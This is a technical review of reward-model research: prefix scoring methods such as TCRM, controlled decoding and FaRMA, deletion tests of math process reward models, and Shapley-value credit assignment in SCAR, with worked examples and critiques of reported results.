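The prefix scores also generalize to other data about as well as final scores do, though both sometimes generalize poorly. A Llama-based TCRM trained on UltraFeedback, a set of preferences labeled by an AI model, picked the better response in HH-RLHF 54.5% of the time when scoring half responses and 56.5% of the time when scoring finished ones.

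Nikulkov's clearest example is a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. The response gives 10 instead of 8 and gets the other numbers right. In an ordinary reward model, the score fluctuates along the whole list. In the TCRM version, it drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers over the correct numbers that follow. In another version of the response, the score falls when the list continues to an eleventh number.

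### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, or report that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, so a model that reports an error in every solution does badly. Nikulkov trained a Llama-based TCRM on solutions labeled only by whether the final answer was correct. He then marked a step as wrong if the TCRM's score fell too far between the end of the previous step and the end of that one.

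This model averaged 44.9, slightly above the best earlier method trained on outcomes alone, at 43.2. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model trained on step labels reached 78.3, and size explains little of the difference, because a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 73.5. Step labels don't guarantee a high score, since two older 8-billion-parameter models trained on them scored below 30. The TCRM version trained on general preferences instead of mathematics scored 23.7, so coherent prefix scores don't by themselves make a reward model good at checking arithmetic.

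This kind of gap is expected given the training target. An expected score falls when success becomes less likely, and a wrong step is only one possible reason. A correct step can lower the score if it leads into an approach that rarely works, while an error can lower it only slightly if the solution was already very likely to fail.

### How close the scores come to an expectation

Nikulkov checked whether the prefix scores are expected values of the final score. If they were, the final score minus the prefix score would be uncorrelated with the prefix score. He found a positive correlation. Responses with high prefix scores tended to finish even higher, and those with low prefix scores even lower, so the prefix scores are too close to the middle.

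Two other patterns in his tests aren't necessarily faults. Early scores were too low for the preferred response in each pair and too high for the rejected one. A model that perfectly predicted the expected final score would show the same pattern, because sorting responses by their eventual verdict uses information that the prefix doesn't contain. The prediction error also stayed above zero up to the last word, because the response can continue until the closing marker appears. For example, in an answer about the capital of Italy, "Rome" could still become "Rome, GA".

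### What other prefix scores estimate

Other methods also train evaluators on prefixes, but their scores estimate different things. For comparison, suppose a second opening to the pen question, "You get", always continues to "You get 8 dollars back", which is correct but terse and scores 1.

| Training method | What a prefix score estimates | Score for the slip |
|---|---|---|
| TCRM | Expected final score with writers like those in the training data | −0.4 |
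| Controlled decoding | Expected final score with one chosen language model as the writer | −0.4, if that model has the probabilities above |
| Bradley-Terry loss on prefixes | Odds that the finished response wins a comparison | About 0.8 below "You get" |
| Best continuation | Final score of the best possible ending | 4 |
| Prediction of success | Probability of a correct final answer | 0.3 |
| Step labels | Probability that the latest step is correct | Near 0 |

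**Controlled decoding.** The method closest to TCRM is in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024). It leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a separate prefix scorer to predict the expected reward when a particular language model writes the rest of the response. One version has that language model write complete responses and trains the scorer to predict the final reward from every prefix. The other trains the scorer to match the average of its own values for all possible next tokens, weighted by the language model's probabilities. This second version can learn from responses that the language model didn't write, but it needs access to those probabilities. In both versions, the score assumes that a known language model will finish the response, whereas a TCRM score assumes continuations from whatever mixture of people and models produced the preference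 data.

**Bradley-Terry loss on prefixes.** Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in a preference pair to the same length and let the shortened versions inherit the verdict. A prefix of a winning response counts as a winner even if nobody would have preferred it as it stands. They prove that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the score difference gives the probability that one prefix belongs to the response that wins:

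$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_{1:i}) - r(x,y'_{1:j})\big) = P\big(y \succ y' \mid x,\, y_{1:i},\, y'_{1:j}\big)$$

This differs from comparing expected scores. Against "You get", the three endings of the slip win with probabilities of about 5%, 95% and 2%, so the slip wins 31% of the time overall, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.8. The gap in expected scores is 1.4, which would give a win rate of only 20%.

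A single score for each opening cannot always satisfy the lemma. A third opening that always leads to a response scoring 4 should score 3 points above "You get", which would put it 3.8 above the slip. But the slip beats it about 15% of the time because of its one good ending, and that win rate requires a gap of only 1.7. No three scores meet all of these requirements, however flexible the network, so training reaches a compromise that depends on how often each pair is compared in the data.

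In later work, Rashid and colleagues point out a related weakness. Suppose the best response to a prompt shares its opening with two poor ones, and a mediocre response with a different opening loses to the best one but beats both poor ones. The opening that leads to the best response wins only one of the three comparisons, so it gets the lower score.

Training on prefixes still helped in some tests. When the software always took the token with the highest total, the prefix-trained method earned an average reward of 2.06 on Reddit summaries, compared with 1.57 for ARGS. The two methods tied on dialogues.

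The later method, FaRMA, avoids the dependence on frequencies by scoring a prefix according to its best possible ending. It trains with the Bradley-Terry loss on finished responses, plus a term that pulls each prefix's score toward the highest score among all possible next tokens. The network scores the whole vocabulary at once to keep the computation manageable. On Reddit summaries, FaRMA had an average reward of 2.05 and took 5 minutes, compared with 1.56 and 31 minutes for the prefix-trained Bradley-Terry model.

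But scoring a prefix by its best continuation is very lenient, because almost any bad start can lead to a good response if the next sentence is "That was wrong, so let me start again." Taking the maximum over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens also tends to select tokens whose scores are erroneously high.

**Implicit process rewards.** Some evaluators have no scoring layer. Their score for a response is a log-likelihood ratio,

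$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the trained language model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before training and $\beta$ is a constant. Because a language model's probability for a text is a product over tokens, this score is a sum over tokens, and adding up the terms so far gives a prefix score for free. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object that training constrains only the total for the complete response and not its spread over the tokens, which is the same gap as in ordinary reward models.

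In practice the spread isn't arbitrary. When Nikulkov trained such models on his preference data, they picked the better of two half-finished responses 73.6% to 79.8% of the time. They beat TCRM on three of the seven base models, but their accuracy on finished responses was lower, between 78.2% and 84.4%. Half of a sum is part of the whole sum, so the two are related, which may be why the prefix scores did so well without training.

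Gao and colleagues keep the ratio but divide it by the length of the prefix and train it at every token to predict whether the final answer will be correct. On ProcessBench, this raised the average from 25.4 to 39.1 for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 42.2 to 45.6 for the 8-billion-parameter one. It made no real difference when the larger model was used to choose among complete solutions (46.8 against 46.7), so the benefit was mostly in the prefix scores. The scores aren't literal probabilities, because the training uses balanced data and pushes successful and unsuccessful prefixes apart by a margin.

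**Scores with a stated reliability.** Many process reward models learn from sampled continuations. A language model finishes the same prefix, say, 16 times, and the share of correct answers becomes the label. If 12 are correct, the label is 0.75, but another 16 attempts could easily produce 10 or 14. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a model, BetaPRM, to predict the count and not the ratio. It returns a success probability $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which together describe a range of plausible probabilities with standard deviation

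$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

With $\mu = 0.75$, a concentration of 3 gives a standard deviation of 0.22, and a concentration of 99 gives 0.04. The concentration doesn't measure whether the prefix is good. A prefix that succeeds exactly half the time can have a high concentration if the model is confident in that rate.

On mathematical problems with images, BetaPRM improved the choice among 16 solutions by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the base model. Part of this gain may come from its selection rule, which penalized solutions with many uncertain steps; the ordinary model had no such rule. BetaPRM was about as good as the ordinary model at finding wrong steps. Its reliability figure, $\kappa$, may not help with scoring odd text, because the same network produces it from the same input as the score, and training does not ensure that $\kappa$ is low for text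 unlike any the network has seen.

### Dependence on the writer

The expected score of −0.4 for the slip holds only for writers with the stated probabilities. For a more careful writer, who corrects the error 80% of the time and has a 10% chance of each bad ending, the expected score is 2.7.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Nikulkov's frozen TCRM kept working as a value model while PPO changed the language model it was scoring. But PPO limits how far the language model changes, so this is weak evidence that the TCRM would keep working on text from a very different writer. Mudgal and colleagues report that a prefix scorer trained for one language model also improved another. Gao and colleagues are more cautious and keep retraining their reward model on recent responses.

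### Prospects and merit

An expected score measures how a response is likely to turn out, which can differ from how good the existing words are. *From Outcomes to Processes* has some evidence of how often the two differ. It had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 stand in for human readers and compare responses cut to the same length. Their choices matched the verdict on the full responses less than 45% of the time after 5 tokens and less than 65% after 50. The first figure may mostly reflect guesswork, because five tokens give a judge very little to compare. The second is harder to explain that way, and it means that a prefix-trained model that predicted the final verdict perfectly would still often disagree with these judges about the truncated responses.

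In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model so that its hidden states partway through a good response resemble those later in it. This helped the model tell promising partial solutions from unpromising ones, but they list the same issue as a limitation, that an unfinished text can score highly just because it is likely to end well. They note that a developer may want incomplete creative writing to score low. An expected final score is the wrong measure of whether half an answer would satisfy a reader as it stands.

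### Text with a hole in the middle

Prefix training defines how to score a response whose end is missing, but not one with a blank in the middle, such as "Four pens cost ____ dollars. The change is 20 − 12 = 8 dollars." This response continues to its closing marker, so a researcher would use the score at the final token. TCRM's two added terms use that score as a fixed target and don't train it directly. Only the Bradley-Terry loss does, and it has the same weakness with blanks as in any other reward model.

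The scores before the end are no better founded. After the blank, the network computes an expected final score for a response whose writer really left a blank there. Estimating the original response's expected score from the visible words on both sides would instead require averaging over ways of filling the gap. A developer could try to train the network to estimate this score by blanking out random passages and keeping the original response's final score as the target, since the squared-error argument works for any visible part of a text. Hase and colleagues similarly trained classifiers on ablated inputs with the original labels. Nikulkov trained and tested his models only on responses cut off at the end.

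## Removing the question or half the solution in mathematics

Mathematical solutions suit deletion experiments because anyone can check the final answer and the text divides naturally into a question and a series of steps. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted or replaced these parts and recorded how reward models' scores changed. Deleting the question changed the scores least. They concluded that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it correctly answers its question, but their data support a narrower claim.

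### Models, edits and measures

Xu and colleagues, at Salesforce, tested four reward models trained to predict correctness. Two are process reward models from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two, a process reward model and an outcome reward model from the RLHFlow project, are based on Llama 3.1 8B. The models' scores estimate probabilities, so comparing them across questions makes sense. For the process reward models, the group used only the score at the last step of the remaining text.

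Qwen2.5-Math and Llama 3.2 models wrote the solutions to questions from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH500 (competition problems), OlympiadBench, GaoKao-2023-En (a Chinese university entrance exam in English) and Minerva Math (university-level science problems).

In four of the edits, Xu and colleagues removed the question, the first half of the steps, the last half of the steps, or all the steps, which left only the final answer. Two more edits kept the whole solution but changed the question, either by replacing its numbers with random values or by using the question from another solution.

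They measured the effects in three ways:

- The absolute change in score, $|r - r^*|$, where $r$ is the original score and $r^*$ the score after the edit. This used 32 solutions per question and the smaller Skywork model.
- Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the edit leaves the order of a question's solutions intact and about 0 if it scrambles them.
- Best-of-N accuracy. The reward model picks the highest-scoring of $N$ solutions after the edit, and the experimenters check whether the chosen solution has the right answer.

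### The order of effects

Removing the question generally changed scores the least. Removing the last half of the steps often had a larger effect than removing the first half, and leaving only the answer had the largest effect of the four deletions. Replacing the question with an unrelated one changed scores moderately, and changing the numbers in the question changed them more, especially on GSM8K. Rank correlations with the original order of solutions were also highest when only the question was removed.

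With 16 candidates and the smaller Skywork model, average accuracy was 66.5% with the full text, 66.1% without the question, 65.5% without the first half of the steps and 64.6% without the last half. It was 64.4% with no selection at all. Results for all four reward models are available with 8 candidates, averaged over four collections (GaoKao was not among them):

| Text that the reward model scored | Skywork 1.5B (%) | Skywork 7B (%) | Llama outcome model (%) | Llama process model (%) |
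|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Full text | 66.2 | 66.7 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| No question | 66.0 | 65.8 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| No first half | 65.5 | 66.2 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| No last half | 64.2 | 64.3 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Unrelated question | 65.2 | 64.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

The Skywork models chose among solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the Llama-based ones among solutions by a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

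The Skywork columns reveal little about the effect of deletions. Even with the full text, selection raised accuracy by only about two points, so no deletion could lower it by much more than that unless it made selection worse than blind choice. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports results for the same Qwen model on these four collections. At least one of eight solutions was correct for about 75% of the questions, so a perfect selector would have gained about ten points. Taking the most common of the eight answers gave about 67%, as good as either Skywork model.

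Differences of a few tenths of a point are also well within the noise. With 16 candidates, removing the question raised the smaller Skywork model's accuracy on MATH500 and OlympiadBench and lowered it on GSM8K and Minerva Math. The Minerva loss of 1.5 points is four questions out of 272. With 8 candidates, the same reward model did better on MATH500 without the last half of each solution (87.0%) than with the full solutions (84.6%), but this is not good evidence that the endings were harmful.

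The Llama columns are more informative because selection raised accuracy there by eight to ten points. In those columns, removing the question lowered the outcome model's accuracy by 3 points, nearly a third of its gain. On GSM8K alone, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 68.6%, or about 80 fewer correct answers out of 1,319. Xu and colleagues call the loss minor, but it is as large as the loss from removing half the solution. At least for this reward model, the best-of-N figures don't support the claim that the question matters less than the steps.

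### What a score without the question should be

Xu and colleagues define the ideal reward as the probability that a solution $y$ is correct given the question $x$. Without the question, the best an evaluator could do is to average over the questions that the solution might be answering:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid y) = \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid y)\, P(\text{correct} \mid x', y)$$

If the solution makes its question obvious, one term dominates the sum, and removing the question should hardly change the score. The solution "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. The change is 20 − 12 = 8 dollars" gives the number of pens, the price and the amount paid. A person who had never seen the question could reconstruct it and confirm the answer. A good judge of correctness would therefore also change its score only slightly, so a small change is not evidence for the coherence reading.

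An evaluator needs the question to catch a solver's misreading of it. If a solver writes "Five pens cost 5 × 3 = 15 dollars. The change is 20 − 15 = 5 dollars" but the customer bought four pens, the arithmetic is correct and the error is visible only by comparison with the question. Perhaps the weak Llama solver misread questions more often than the Qwen solver did, which would help explain why its reward models lost more, but Xu and colleagues did not sort the errors by type.

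Language models can sometimes reconstruct a missing question from much less than a worked solution. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the answer options from multiple-choice tests. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. The researchers also asked one model to guess the question and then answer its guess. Among 43 cases where this led to the right option and the guessed question was answerable, 42% of the guesses matched the meaning of the real question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) finds that newer models also score above chance without the question.

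A model that can succeed without the question may still use the question when it is given. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, make this point about classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier trained on the second sentence alone was right 70% of the time, so the first sentence seemed unnecessary. Srikanth and Rudinger then rewrote the first sentence in 300 examples so that the correct label changed. A classifier trained on both sentences usually gave the new label, with 76% to 90% accuracy on five of the six kinds of label change and 42% on the other.

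Changing the numbers in a mathematical question is the same kind of test, since it makes a correct solution wrong while leaving its text unchanged. This affected the reward models more than any other change to the question, which is hard to reconcile with the heading Xu and colleagues gave the result, "Questions Matters Little".

### What half a solution should score

Xu and colleagues take the large score changes after removing steps as a sign that reward models depend on familiar, complete patterns of reasoning. A simpler explanation for the Skywork models is that they estimate the probability of eventual success after each step. A solution cut at the halfway point is therefore ordinary input for them, and its score should differ from the complete solution's.

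Suppose a solution has a 70% chance of success at its midpoint. An ideal evaluator scores it 0.7 at that point, then scores the finished solution 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score changes by 0.3 in 70% of cases and by 0.7 in the other 30%, so the average absolute change is 0.42, or $2p(1-p)$ for any midpoint probability $p$. Xu and colleagues call this quantity an error, although the evaluator in this example has made none. A signed average would have been more useful, because an ideal evaluator's rises and falls cancel out.

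The drop in best-of-N accuracy is just as unsurprising, because an evaluator given only the first half of a solution can't detect errors in the second. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that many process reward models give a large share of solutions their lowest step score at the final answer, which is a reason to expect a large effect from removing the ending in particular.

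The effect of removing the first half is harder to interpret. The remaining text may use undefined quantities, and training on prefixes doesn't cover solutions that begin in the middle. The score could change because the evaluator lacks the earlier calculations or because the opening is odd. The second effect would be a form of missingness bias.

When only the answer remains, the reward model has no written work to check. It has to solve the problem itself without writing out any steps, which a 1.5-billion-parameter model can seldom do for olympiad problems, so its score should move toward the share of such answers that are right. The changes were especially large on MATH500 and OlympiadBench, where the problems are harder than those in GSM8K. This shows that the reward model needs written steps to judge an answer, as most human graders would.

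### Unrelated questions and changed numbers

A solution to a different question is wrong, so it would be worrying if the score stayed high. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, recommend such swaps over deletions because a swapped input keeps the usual form and has a known correct label, since two unrelated sentences neither support nor contradict each other. They also count only cases where the model originally predicted a relation, because otherwise its output need not change.

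Xu and colleagues make no such restriction. If an evaluator gave every correct solution 1 and every incorrect one 0, pairing the solutions with an unrelated question would lower the correct ones to 0 and leave the incorrect ones at 0. The average drop would then equal the share of solutions that were correct, which is 0.8 for a solver that is right 80% of the time and 0.3 for one that is right 30%. This may be why the effects of both question changes stood out on GSM8K, the easiest collection. Comparing only solutions that originally scored high would remove the problem.

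The best-of-N results under unrelated questions are what a judge of correctness would produce. If all eight candidates are wrong answers to the question shown, such a judge can only choose among them arbitrarily. The Llama-based reward models' accuracy fell to 24.0% and 23.2%, close to the 24.8% without selection. An evaluator that ignored the question would have kept its whole ten-point gain, yet Xu and colleagues interpret the results as further evidence that reward models favor consistency over comprehension. The smaller Skywork model did keep part of its gain, but only about a point, which is weak evidence on these collections.

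One result does fit the coherence reading. Changing the numbers in the question and substituting an unrelated question both make a correct solution wrong, but changing the numbers affected the scores more. An evaluator that looked for contradictions would behave this way. A solution with four pens contradicts a question that now has seven, but it doesn't contradict anything specific in a question about spiders, and its arithmetic is still correct.

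### Replications and related tests

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, repeated several of these edits on the larger Skywork model and on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model trained to find the first wrong step. They edited solutions from ProcessBench and recorded the signed change in score, using the last step's score for Skywork and the lowest step score for Qwen.

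| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |

As before, changing the numbers had by far the largest effect of the three edits to the question. The Qwen model's scores fell by an average of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they must have started at an average of at least 0.85 and ended at 0.15 or less, which means the model rejected nearly all of these solutions. When the question was replaced with an unrelated one, its scores fell by an average of 0.32, which suggests that many solutions to the wrong problem still scored well. The gap that Xu and colleagues saw in one small model therefore appears in two larger ones.

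Tiwari and colleagues' results for unrelated questions are inconsistent. Their main text describes Skywork's changes as peaking near −0.8 and Qwen's near zero, but the averages in their appendix show the opposite pattern, so it is unclear which model is better at detecting a mismatch.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models detect fluent text more than they verify reasoning. The results for changed numbers contradict this, because changing a number leaves the solution just as fluent. Skywork's small score change in response to false assumptions is also weak evidence for their conclusion. In their example, the inserted sentence assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, but the rest of the calculation is unchanged, so a model that predicts whether the final answer will be right need not lower its score much.

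Reward models trained on general preferences seem to depend less on the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in score between paired responses, then replaced the prompt with random others and measured it again. With one Llama-based reward model, the differences stayed centered on their original values. They point out that the Bradley-Terry loss permits this because most response pairs occur with only one prompt in the training data, so a model can learn which response won without considering the prompt. The reward model had trained on the datasets these pairs came from, so it may depend more on the prompt when the responses are new.

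The prompt still affects such evaluators in other ways. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction. The correlations between prompts' average scores and their average human ratings fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. Responses to the same original prompt still got similar scores, which suggests that a response contains recognizable traces of its prompt even outside mathematics.

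### A control that would separate the explanations

"Coherence" covers two different things in this debate, agreement among a solution's own steps and agreement between the solution and the numbers in its question. The changed-number tests rule out an evaluator that checks only the steps against each other. They don't distinguish one that also matches the numbers from one that follows the reasoning. Three solutions to the pen question would do so:

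| Solution | Checks the steps only | Also matches the question's numbers | Checks correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. The change is 20 − 12 = 8 dollars." | High | High | High |
| "Five pens cost 5 × 3 = 15 dollars. The change is 20 − 15 = 5 dollars." | High | Low | Low |
| "Four pens cost 4 + 3 = 7 dollars. The change is 20 − 7 = 13 dollars." | High | High | Low |

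The last solution uses the right numbers, its arithmetic is correct and its second step follows from its first, but it adds where it should multiply. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Tiwari and colleagues report a test built from solutions like this one. ProcessBench surely contains some, but its labels mark where the first error occurs, not what kind it is. An experimenter could write many such triples with matched length and wording and score them all with the question intact. Every text would then be a complete response to its own prompt, so an unfamiliar gap in the text couldn't explain the result.

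## Dividing a reward among the parts of a response

Deleting a sentence and recording the change in score is enough for studying a reward model, but training a language model on such measurements requires credits for the parts that add up to the reward for the whole response. Ordinary RLHF gives the reward only at the last token, so the training algorithm has to infer from many responses which words were responsible. This is called the credit assignment problem. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses it with Shapley values, which it computes by having the reward model score each response many times with different parts missing.

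### How SCAR computes credits

Suppose a response has $N$ parts, which may be tokens, phrases or sentences. For any subset $S$ of the parts, let $v(S)$ be the reward model's score for a version of the response that keeps only the parts in $S$. The credit for part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what part $i$ adds when the parts in $S$ are already there. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the parts in which exactly those in $S$ come before part $i$, so the sum is the average effect of adding part $i$ over all orderings.

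Shapley values are the only credits that meet four conditions: they add up to the score of the whole, parts with equal effects get equal credit, a part that never changes the score gets nothing, and a part's credit for the sum of two scores is the sum of its credits for each. Cao and colleagues base their case for SCAR largely on this uniqueness. But the conditions govern only how the scores are divided and place no requirement on $v$ itself, and every $v(S)$ except the score of the full response comes from altered text.

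SCAR sets $v(\emptyset) = 0$ for the empty subset without running the reward model. For every other subset, it leaves the kept tokens in their original order and fills the removed positions with empty spaces. Cao and colleagues call this a practical approximation of the ideal $v(S)$, which is the expected reward when the parts in $S$ stay fixed and the language model in training rewrites the rest. They also list the assumption that a reward model can meaningfully score partial text as a limitation.

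*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), a research proposal by one of SCAR's authors, goes further. It criticizes earlier methods for scoring partial responses, which lie outside the reward model's training distribution, and presents SCAR as the solution. But it then describes the same procedure, including the blanks, and a response full of blanks is probably no closer to that distribution than one that stops early.

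The exact formula needs a score for every subset of parts, and a 24-token film review has almost 17 million subsets. To reduce this number, SCAR uses larger parts for longer texts, either phrases from a grammatical parser or whole sentences. It also groups the parts and, when working out credits within one group, keeps or removes each of the other groups as a whole. With this approximation, called the Owen value, the number of scores grows with the square of $N$ instead of doubling with each new part. Even so, 1,000 training steps on summaries took 48 GPU-hours with single tokens as parts and 7 with phrases.

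SCAR assigns each part's credit at the part's last token. A setting $\alpha$ determines how much of the reward SCAR divides this way, and the rest stays at the end of the response. Cao and colleagues divided 80% of the reward in two of their tasks and all of it in the third.

### Two sentences and four sets of scores

Imagine that someone asks for the capital of Australia and gets a reply of two sentences:

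- A: "The capital of Australia is Canberra."
- B: "It became the seat of parliament in 1927."

Suppose the reward model scores the empty response 0, A alone 4, B alone 1, and both together 4. If A is added first, it adds 4 and B then adds nothing. If B is added first, it adds 1 and A then adds 3. Averaging over the two orders gives A a credit of 3.5 and B a credit of 0.5. The leave-one-out effects are 3 for A and 0 for B, which leaves one point of the reward unassigned.

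The other rows of the table show what happens when the scores of the shortened versions change for reasons unrelated to what the sentences contribute.

| Change to the scores | A alone | B alone | Both | Credits (A, B) | Leave-one-out effects (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.5, 0.5 | 3, 0 |
| 3 off each sentence alone | 1 | −2 | 4 | 3.5, 0.5 | 6, 3 |
| 3 off B alone | 4 | −2 | 4 | 5, −1 | 6, 0 |
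| 10 added to every non-empty version | 14 | 11 | 14 | 8.5, 5.5 | 3, 0 |

In the second row, the reward model takes 3 points off any response with a part missing, a simple form of missingness bias. Both leave-one-out effects go up by 3, so sentence B now seems to matter a good deal. The Shapley credits don't change. A's credit is half of $v(A) + v(AB) - v(B)$, so an equal penalty on A alone and B alone cancels. The same happens with any number of parts, as long as the penalty depends only on how many are missing. This is an advantage over leave-one-out effects, though SCAR doesn't mention it.

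Real penalties are unlikely to be equal. Sentence A is a complete answer by itself, whereas B without A begins with an "It" that refers to nothing. If the reward model deducts 3 points for B on its own and none for A on its own, the credits become 5 and −1. A gets more credit than the whole response earned, and B gets negative credit for depending on A, even though it did the reply no harm. Most good prose contains sentences that depend on earlier ones. Training a language model on such credits would somewhat encourage sentences that make sense in isolation.

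The last row shows why the zero point matters. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes nothing that a Bradley-Terry model learned, but SCAR still assigns zero to the empty response, so the 10 points enter the total and each of the two sentences gets 5. With $N$ parts, a shift of $c$ adds $c/N$ to every credit. A shift of −10 would make the credits −1.5 and −4.5, giving the sentence that answers the question a negative reward.

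The sign of a SCAR credit is meaningful only if a score of zero is too. Cao and colleagues illustrate their method with a film review in which "moving" gets +4.0, "powerful" +2.2, "disturbing" −0.5 and "sit" (from "disturbing to sit through") −1.8. They cite negative credit as an advantage over an older method based on the reward model's attention weights, which can't assign it. The scores in this example come from a sentiment classifier trained on labeled reviews, so zero may be a reasonable dividing line. Adding 34 to the score would have raised the credit of each of the review's 17 units by 2, leaving none negative. Training a reward model on comparisons, by contrast, doesn't rule out such a shift.

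An obvious fix is to use the reward model's score for an empty response as $v(\emptyset)$. The shift then cancels, but every credit depends on the score of an empty string, which for COMET varied with the source sentence.

### Refilling the gaps

Having the language model rewrite whatever is missing, the ideal that Cao and colleagues describe, would fix both the holes and the zero point. The reward model would score only complete replies, and $v(\emptyset)$ would be the average score of the language model's replies to that prompt. Suppose this average is 2 in the Canberra example, replies that keep A and rewrite B average 3.8, and replies that keep B and rewrite A average 3. The credits are then 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B. They add up to 2, the amount by which the actual reply's score exceeds the average for the prompt, and adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

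Rewriting B is easy, because language models write from left to right. Rewriting A while keeping B is harder. A new first sentence, written without regard to what follows, might be "The capital of Australia is Sydney," and the kept sentence about 1927 would then be false. This produces spliced text, as interventional filling does for classifiers. To avoid it, the developer would have to favor first sentences that the language model would plausibly follow with B, which takes many more samples. Even without those extra samples, training on one six-sentence reply would mean generating 504 texts, eight rewrites for each of the 63 subsets with at least one sentence missing.

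Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, avoid splices with a different rule. They study agents that take a series of actions, and they compute Shapley values by replacing some of the actions with fresh samples from a baseline policy, normally the agent's own. If a replacement leads the agent into a different state, the agent also chooses its later actions afresh until it returns to the original path. In text, the state would be everything written so far, and a changed text never changes back, so rewriting sentence A would always force a rewrite of B. This would prevent mismatched pairs, but the credits would no longer reflect B's worth without A, because B would never appear without A. They tested the method on small problems with a limited number of states, where resampling takes little compute, and not on language models.

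### Results on three tasks

Cao and colleagues trained language models with PPO on three tasks: GPT-2 small on positive film reviews, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia on summaries of Reddit posts, and OpenLLaMA 7B on helpful replies from HH-RLHF. Besides SCAR and ordinary RLHF, they tested an even split, which gives every token the same share of the reward. The average test-set rewards over five training runs were:

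| Task | Single final reward | Even split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful replies | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The even split contains no information about which words matter, but on film reviews it scored 0.87 points higher than a single final reward, more than a third of SCAR's gain of 2.41. The 0.87 gain is uncertain because results with the single reward varied by about 0.86 between runs. On summaries the even split made almost no difference, and on helpful replies it did worse than the single reward. SCAR beat the even split on all three tasks, so spreading out the reward can't fully explain SCAR's results.

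These scores come from the same evaluator that supplied the training rewards. Other judges also preferred SCAR's outputs, but by smaller margins than the rewards might suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose SCAR's summaries over those from ordinary RLHF 61.2% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo chose SCAR's replies 56.3% of the time. Cao and colleagues did not have the judges compare SCAR with the even split, which would have been a better test of whether the credits are any good.

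### Why better training does not prove the credits right

Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR preserves the optimal policy, meaning that the best language model under the original reward is also the best under the divided one. The credits for a response sum to its original reward, so every language model has the same expected total as before, and the ranking of models does not change.

The proof holds for any division of the full reward, not just one based on Shapley values. A developer could give the whole reward to the first word, divide it in proportion to the number of letters in each word, or draw random shares that sum to one. The proof does require that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With a discount of 10% per sentence, credits of 3.5 and 0.5 are worth 3.95, while 4 points at the end of the second sentence are worth 3.6, so the division could change which response is best.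 SCAR, like most RLHF, uses no discount. The theorem can therefore reassure a developer that dividing the reward won't change which response is best, but it doesn't show whether sentence A deserved its 3.5.

Even if the division doesn't change the optimum, it can affect how quickly and reliably training reaches it. PPO credits each token with the rewards that arrive from that token onward. When the whole reward comes at the end, the words of sentence B get credit for the quality of the earlier sentence A, which they did not affect. This averages out over thousands of responses, but it adds noise. Giving the reward for A when A ends removes some of that noise, and even a crude division may remove much of it.

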